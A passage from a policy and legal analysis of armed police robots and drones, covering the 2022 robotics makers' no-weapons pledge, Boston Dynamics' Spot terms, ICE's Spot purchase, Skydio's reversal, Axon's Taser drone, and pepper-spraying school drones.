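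Police groups and gun-rights advocates would both like to weaken the bans, but in different ways. The California police chiefs did not object to banning armed robots for civilians and would have been satisfied with a wider police exemption. That exemption would make the law worse for a gun owner, because police could have armed robots while residents could not.

### The Senate since July

The Massachusetts Senate received H.5444 on May 21, 2026, and sent it to its Ways and Means Committee. The bill had no later recorded action as of the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). The Senate's own version, introduced by Michael Moore, was in the same committee in April (Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies*).

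Formal sessions ended on July 31. Mintz had suggested that legislators might attach the ban to a larger economic development bill, but there is no sign that they did.

The legislature can still pass bills in informal sessions until the next legislature takes office in early January 2027, but a single member's objection is normally enough to stop a bill in those sessions. If the Senate amended H.5444, even just to correct the training clause, the House would have to agree to the change, and Gaskey could then block the bill alone.

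## Manufacturers' promises and armed drones for schools

Where no statute restricts armed ground robots, the manufacturer's rules may be the only limit on how a buyer uses one. The EFF argues that whether American police arm their drones now depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on laws. That claim is more accurate for ground robots than for drones, because the federal ban covers drones.

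### The 2022 open letter

On October 6, 2022, six robotics companies led by Boston Dynamics publicly pledged not to arm their robots or support others who do. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) first reported the pledge. The other companies were Agility Robotics, which makes two-legged warehouse robots; ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots; Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of research vehicles; Open Robotics, which developed robot software; and Unitree, a Chinese company that sells inexpensive robot dogs.

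The companies were reacting to videos people had posted of homemade armed robots. According to The Robot Report, the signers had made some of the robots. One video that spread that summer showed a robot dog, apparently a Unitree, firing a submachine gun strapped to its back.

In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the signers promise not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them. They also promise to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk.

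The promise covers only "general-purpose" robots, so a company could keep it and still design a separate machine as a weapon for an army. The signers added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. Military drones and bomb-squad robots are therefore outside the letter, but it is unclear what the signers thought of a new police robot with a stun gun. They did not define "weaponize" and set up no way to check on one another or expel a member.

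Open Robotics maintained the Robot Operating System, free software that anyone may download and use for any purpose. The company could decline to help someone build an armed robot, but it could not withhold the software. The U.S. Army was already sponsoring a military version.

Fortune (2022) reported that Ghost Robotics and Tesla did not sign the pledge. Tesla had only recently shown a prototype of its humanoid robot, so its absence is weak evidence of any plan to arm it. Ghost Robotics was already selling four-legged robots to armed forces and had shown one with a gun. By 2023 the U.S. Army was exploring how to mount its new infantry rifle on the company's Vision 60 robot, according to Janes (2023).

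### What gives a pledge force

Nobody can sue a signer merely for breaking an open letter, because the letter is not a contract. A pledge has practical force when the company also writes it into its contracts, turns customers away, or keeps some technical control of the robot after delivery. Boston Dynamics does all three to some extent.

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), as revised in December 2025, prohibits buyers from intentionally using the robot as a weapon, to "enable any weapon," or to harm or intimidate people or animals. These terms are broader than the weapon bans in the state bills because they cover intimidation by an unarmed robot. Police who used a Spot to frighten a man out of a corner might violate them. The phrase "enable any weapon" might also cover using Spot's camera to help a police sniper aim.

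A buyer who breaks the rule loses the warranty and the license to use the robot's software, and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions. If someone is hurt and sues the company, the buyer generally has to cover the cost. American police departments must also publish a policy on how they will use Spot before the first robot arrives, and the policy should address weaponization.

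Refusing a sale is the simplest control, because the company has nothing to enforce afterward. In 2020 Boston Dynamics turned down a customer who wanted a Spot robot for a haunted house, according to an Associated Press story carried by Gadgets 360. The company writes in *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* that it talks to prospective customers about their plans, though this screening works only if they tell the truth.

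Boston Dynamics has less control over a robot after delivery, especially if the customer bought it. A buyer becomes the owner on delivery, and the sales terms give the company no right to inspect the robot or take it back. Under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the company still owns a leased robot, may inspect it on ten days' notice, and may repossess it after receiving credible information that the customer intends to break an important term. New York's police leased their first Spot, so the company had more control over them in this respect than it has over the departments that now buy.

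A company can switch off a misused robot only if it learns of the misuse and can send the robot a command. A Spot that its owner keeps off the internet may never receive a command to shut down. Public disapproval is a weak substitute. In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let strangers drive it around a mock gallery over the internet, even though Boston Dynamics had condemned the project beforehand.

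### Resale, modification and new owners

A person who buys a used Spot has not agreed to the original buyer's contract. The software license is not transferable, so Boston Dynamics could argue that the new owner has no right to run the robot, and it could refuse repairs and updates. But it would first have to learn that the robot had been resold. A new owner who replaced the software would need nothing more from the company.

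Detecting a weapon automatically is difficult. Spot is built to carry equipment, and a pistol bolted to its back with its own battery and radio need not exchange any data with the robot. The robot's sensors may detect only a few extra pounds of load.

Ordinarily, only Boston Dynamics can enforce its sales terms, though someone injured by an armed Spot could sue the operator. The company may overlook a breach or agree to different terms with a particular customer, and a new owner of the company could drop the weapons rule for future sales. Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023, and a company that acquires another is not automatically bound by a promise the other made in an open letter.

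Unitree is the hardest case for the 2022 pledge. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. The company has denied selling to the Chinese military. If the denial is true, the army got the robots through someone else and the pledge failed because Unitree could not control resale; if it is false, Unitree broke the pledge. The other signers have no agreed way to find out which happened, and the pledge sets no penalty either way. Unitree's robots are also much cheaper than Spot. Basic models sell for a few thousand dollars or less, so a hobbyist who wants to arm one has little reason to try a more expensive brand with stricter terms.

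### ICE and Spot

In late August 2026 a public Homeland Security database listed a plan by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to buy Spot robots. ICE expected to spend $1 million to $2 million, without competing bids, on robots for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment," and gave the place of performance as Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia (The Next Web, *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition*, 2026). The next day ICE posted a separate market-research notice about four-legged robots, which included draft specifications but did not commit the agency to buying any (Caldwell, *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push*, 2026).

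ICE went ahead with the purchase on September 25. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found a federal contract record for an order of $1,304,296. The robots, which are for ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs, are a version of Spot called Cerberus that the seller customizes for bomb disposal and for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Despite the office's name, nothing in the published records suggests that ICE plans to arm them, and tactical teams commonly use robots to look inside a building before officers enter.

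ICE described the robot as an additional safety tool that does not replace human judgment. Boston Dynamics responded that its terms strictly prohibit any attempt to weaponize its robots, but it did not answer questions about what would happen if a customer broke them, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026).

Boston Dynamics' sales terms may not bind ICE. The agency bought the robots from RADeCO, an authorized distributor in Connecticut, so its contract is with RADeCO. Whether ICE accepted the weapons rule depends on whether RADeCO included it in the sale. Some of the terms could not bind a federal agency anyway. For example, agencies generally may not promise to pay a seller's future legal costs without limit, because Congress controls their spending. Boston Dynamics would also have to be willing to disable a robot owned by the federal government, a customer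 it wants to keep.

A rule about weapons does not address most of the objections to this sale. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, one advocate said that the last thing ICE needs is a camera-equipped robot dog that can open doors. An unarmed Spot that opens a door for armed officers probably complies with the 2022 pledge. Boston Dynamics goes further in its published principles, where it promises not to work with anyone who wants to use its robots to violate privacy or civil rights laws. To apply that promise to ICE, the company would have to judge whether a federal agency is breaking the law, possibly before any court has ruled.

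If Boston Dynamics had refused the sale, ICE could have gone to another maker. The agency already owns a different company's robot that sets off smoke bombs, and Ghost Robotics has never signed the pledge.

### Skydio's change of position

Skydio, the largest American drone maker and a major supplier to police, published principles in July 2020 in which it wrote, "We will not put weapons on our drones," and said it would oppose lethal weapons that work without human control. In an interview that month, its chief executive, Adam Bry, also said Skydio would not work with a company that planned to arm its drones, according to Hollister, in *Skydio says it’s not pivoting away from consumer drones*.

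Bry took a different view on The Verge's Decoder podcast on June 15, 2026. In the transcript, *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*, he says he had "gotten some things wrong" and that Skydio's earlier statements had led people to believe it would stop the military from arming its drones. The Army had since experimented with grenade droppers on the drones, and some employees wanted Skydio to stop this, but Bry decided that was not the company's place. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) adds that in 2025 soldiers in Germany dropped live grenades from a Skydio drone with a 3D-printed release.

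Skydio may not have broken the literal words of its promise, which said that "we" would not put weapons on the drones. In Germany, the soldiers did that. The six signers of the 2022 letter also promised not to support others in doing so. Still, few readers in 2020 would have guessed that Skydio's promise allowed a customer to drop grenades, and Bry conceded that people had understood it more broadly.

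He gave two reasons for the change. Soldiers risk their lives and answer to elected leaders, so he thinks they should choose their own weapons. He also thinks usage restrictions drive away the wrong people, a problem known as adverse selection. The American military has lawyers who read the terms of service, so it would comply or buy elsewhere, while terrorists would ignore the terms.

The second argument is much weaker when applied to police. A police department is the kind of customer that reads its contracts, so a no-weapons term would restrain it as intended. Police obeying the term would not make terrorists who ignore it more dangerous. Police also have less need of the weapons, since they are not fighting an enemy with armed drones.

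Bry discussed police separately from the military and did not say that Skydio would let police arm its drones. He argued that local democracy already controls police use because city councils have to approve all of the company's police contracts. But New York City's police fly Skydio drones, and the City Council does not vote on their surveillance equipment. The EFF reads the interview as a sign that Skydio will not restrict any customer. Bry did not say that, though he did not rule it out.

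A manufacturer's promise may matter little in a police department, as a recent case in New Orleans suggests. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* reports that a version of the department's drone manual dated June 21, 2026, allowed weapons on drones with the police superintendent's written approval. The 2024 manual had banned them. On June 24 the city council voted 4 to 3 to spend $250,000 on expanding the department's Skydio program. A local activist group noticed the new wording and began calling council members, and on June 30 the wording disappeared from the website. The police described it as a draft and said they would not arm drones. The activists, rather than the drones' maker, appear to have prompted the change. The federal ban would have applied whatever the manual allowed.

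### Whether consumer law can hold a company to its word

DroneXL reported that Skydio's no-weapons promise was still on its website in June 2026. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has often enforced that ban against companies that broke their published privacy promises. The commission would have to show that Skydio's statement was likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something that mattered to them. A city that chose Skydio partly because of the promise would be a good example of such a buyer.

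The highest court of California, where Skydio is based, held in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that a company's public statements about working conditions in its factories could count as advertising and be challenged as false. The parties settled before any court decided whether Nike's statements were untrue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the state's false advertising laws have had to show that they lost money or property. A resident who simply objects to armed drones therefore could not sue, but the state attorney general could.

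Even a successful case might accomplish little, because the law requires a company's statements to match its conduct, and Skydio could comply by deleting the sentence. Skydio would find it harder to get out of a no-weapons promise that a city had written into its purchase contract.

### Axon's stun-gun drone

Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun and most American police body cameras, had an outside ethics board that advised it on new technology. Its members included Barry Friedman, a co-author of *Regulating Police Robots*. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers.

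On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing a Taser drone that would be stationed in places such as schools to stop mass shootings. The plan was far larger than the trial the board had rejected, and the board had no real chance to review it. Within days Smith paused the project, and nine of the board's twelve members resigned. They objected that the company had disregarded their advice and that the plan depended on extensive camera surveillance. Critics also feared that the drones could stun the wrong student or that hackers could take them over.

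The board could only advise, so resigning was the strongest step its members could take. This worked because Axon sells to thousands of public agencies and cares about its reputation with city councils and the press. But Smith called the decision a "pause" and did not promise to abandon the idea.

Axon later set up a new advisory council. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, which makes small indoor drones for tactical police teams, and in 2024 it bought Dedrone, whose products detect and stop hostile drones. It also sells Skydio's drones to police for emergency response. Axon does not appear to have put a Taser drone on the market, but it now has most of what it would need to build one.

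### How Campus Guardian Angel works

A much smaller company, the startup Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, has since taken up the idea of stopping school shooters with drones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) describes the company's system, Campus Guardian Angel. The school keeps plastic drones in storage boxes around the building. A teacher who sees an attacker presses a panic button or uses an app, and the company's pilots fly the drones remotely. The drones can smash through windows, flash strobe lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel, and ram the attacker at up to 60 miles per hour. They also send live sound and video to police, according to American School & University's *Florida pilot program will use drones to combat school violence*.

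The pilots choose the target and decide when to spray or ram. DroneXL (2026) reports that they work in Texas, so the person using force in a Florida hallway is about a thousand miles away.

Florida's legislature approved $557,000 for a trial in 2025, and the state chose one school in each of three counties. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that the first was Deltona High School, which has 1,700 students and planned to install 39 drones for the 2026–27 school year. The state has since approved another $564,000. Georgia put $550,000 in its 2026 budget and selected five high schools. WABE (2026) reported that one of them, Forsyth Central, declined to take part and that the other four were still deciding in late May. A charter school in Colorado planned to pay for the system itself.

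### The company's case and the critics'

Mithril's founder, Justin Marston, points out that most of the shooting in a school attack happens in the first 120 seconds, usually before police arrive. The company claims that a drone can reach an attacker within 15 seconds. The police response in Uvalde is another argument for the drones, because officers there waited more than an hour to confront a man with a rifle, and a drone's pilot does not face that danger. Georgia legislator Matt Dubnik also sees a use for the drones at schools that have no police officer on campus.

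The 15-second figure seems to cover only the drone's flight. A frightened teacher first has to press the button, and a pilot has to find the attacker among hundreds of running students. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, worries that a pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman. False alarms add to the risk, because American schools receive many hoax threats, sometimes at several schools in one day, and each could send drones into a building full of children.

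The EFF adds that an attacker might shoot at a drone and hit people behind it. Mithril could fairly answer that an attacker shooting at drones has stopped aiming at students. Which effect is larger depends on how crowded the hallway is, and demonstrations with mannequins do not settle it.

The drones have never faced a real attacker, and the company has apparently not published results from its simulations. The state trials are unlikely to supply the missing evidence. The Washington Post has counted 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year, in a country with roughly 100,000 public schools. At that rate, the chance of a shooting at any of eight trial schools in a given year is about one in 800. Florida plans to review the number of violent incidents, measure response times, and ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. Only the response times would be of much use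 in judging whether the drones work, and people may feel safer with a system that fails.

A better test would use unannounced drills with volunteers as attackers, bystanders and police officers. Evaluators could record how often pilots reached the right person, how often they struck someone else, and what happened when the building's wireless network failed. States could require such drills before paying for a second year.

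Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, and now leads the gun-control group March for Our Lives, objects that money spent on responding to shootings can't be used to prevent them. Georgia's trial costs about $110,000 per school. Some security consultants think simpler steps, such as keeping outside doors locked, work just as well.

### Which weapons law applies inside a school

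The federal ban on armed drones probably does not apply while the drones stay indoors, given the FAA's position on indoor flight. If a drone follows an attacker into the parking lot, federal law applies. The company would then have to show that a drone with pepper gel does not carry a dangerous weapon, or get the FAA's authorization. It would also normally need a waiver of the FAA's line-of-sight rule.

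Florida's ban on possessing an armed drone is a bigger problem, because it applies regardless of where the drone flies. The state's general definition of a weapon includes chemical devices, except for self-defense sprays that are designed for a person to carry and contain no more than two ounces of chemical. A pepper-gel dispenser built into a drone probably does not qualify for that exception. On a literal reading, the company, and perhaps school officials who knowingly keep the drones, could be committing a felony.

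A prosecution is very unlikely because the legislature funded the program twice, and courts rarely let a state punish people for doing what its own officials told them was lawful. But the legislature did so through the budget, and Florida's constitution does not let a budget law change other statutes, so a student injured by a drone could still cite the armed-drone law in a lawsuit. The legislature could remove the doubt by passing a short exception for school security drones, but it would have to decide in public what conditions to attach.

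Georgia does not appear to have a law against armed drones. Like most states, it bans weapons on school grounds but exempts people the school authorizes. The Georgia trial may therefore need little legal basis beyond a principal's written permission.

State laws on police drones, such as Illinois's, do not cover a private contractor that a school hires. Massachusetts's general ban would cover the contractor. The ban allows waivers for educational purposes, but being installed in a school does not make a security system educational.

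The law on using force would be simple if the pilot struck an actual gunman, since anyone may use reasonable force to protect others from being killed. It would be harder to apply if the pilot injured a student by mistake. The student could sue under the Fourth Amendment if a court decided that the company was acting for the state. The pilot might then have less protection than a police officer, because in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997) the Supreme Court denied qualified immunity to guards at a privately run prison.

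Florida requires school employees who volunteer to carry guns to complete 144 hours of training, but no Florida statute appears to set training requirements for someone in Texas who uses a drone to ram and spray people in the same schools. The school district's contract with Mithril could set such requirements, and for now it may be the most important legal document governing the drones.

### When a competitor declines to hold back

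Axon's pause kept Taser drones out of schools because few other companies could supply a comparable stun gun. Armed drones still reached schools because Mithril could use pepper gel, which many companies sell. A company's refusal to supply a product works best when customers cannot easily find a substitute. Boston Dynamics is becoming easier to replace as cheaper four-legged robots improve.

The pressure that worked on Axon would also be less effective against Mithril. Axon could drop a drone and keep selling body cameras and stun guns, but Mithril is a startup whose main product is a drone that attacks school shooters, so dropping it would mean giving up most of its business.

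Bry's point about adverse selection is a real problem for any company that acts alone, since a rival may take the orders it refuses. He concludes that companies should stop setting such limits. Boston Dynamics drew the opposite conclusion and supported state bans that would bind its competitors too. State bans are the better answer for weapons inside the United States, because a legislature, unlike a rival company, can punish sellers who ignore the rule.

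Until such laws pass, companies could make their promises easier to check. Boston Dynamics could require its distributors to pass the weapons rule on to every buyer, and announce that it will disable any robot that someone arms. Skydio could state whether its 2020 promise still applies to police. Cities can also put a no-weapons clause in their own purchase contracts and bar later police chiefs from waiving it without a council vote.
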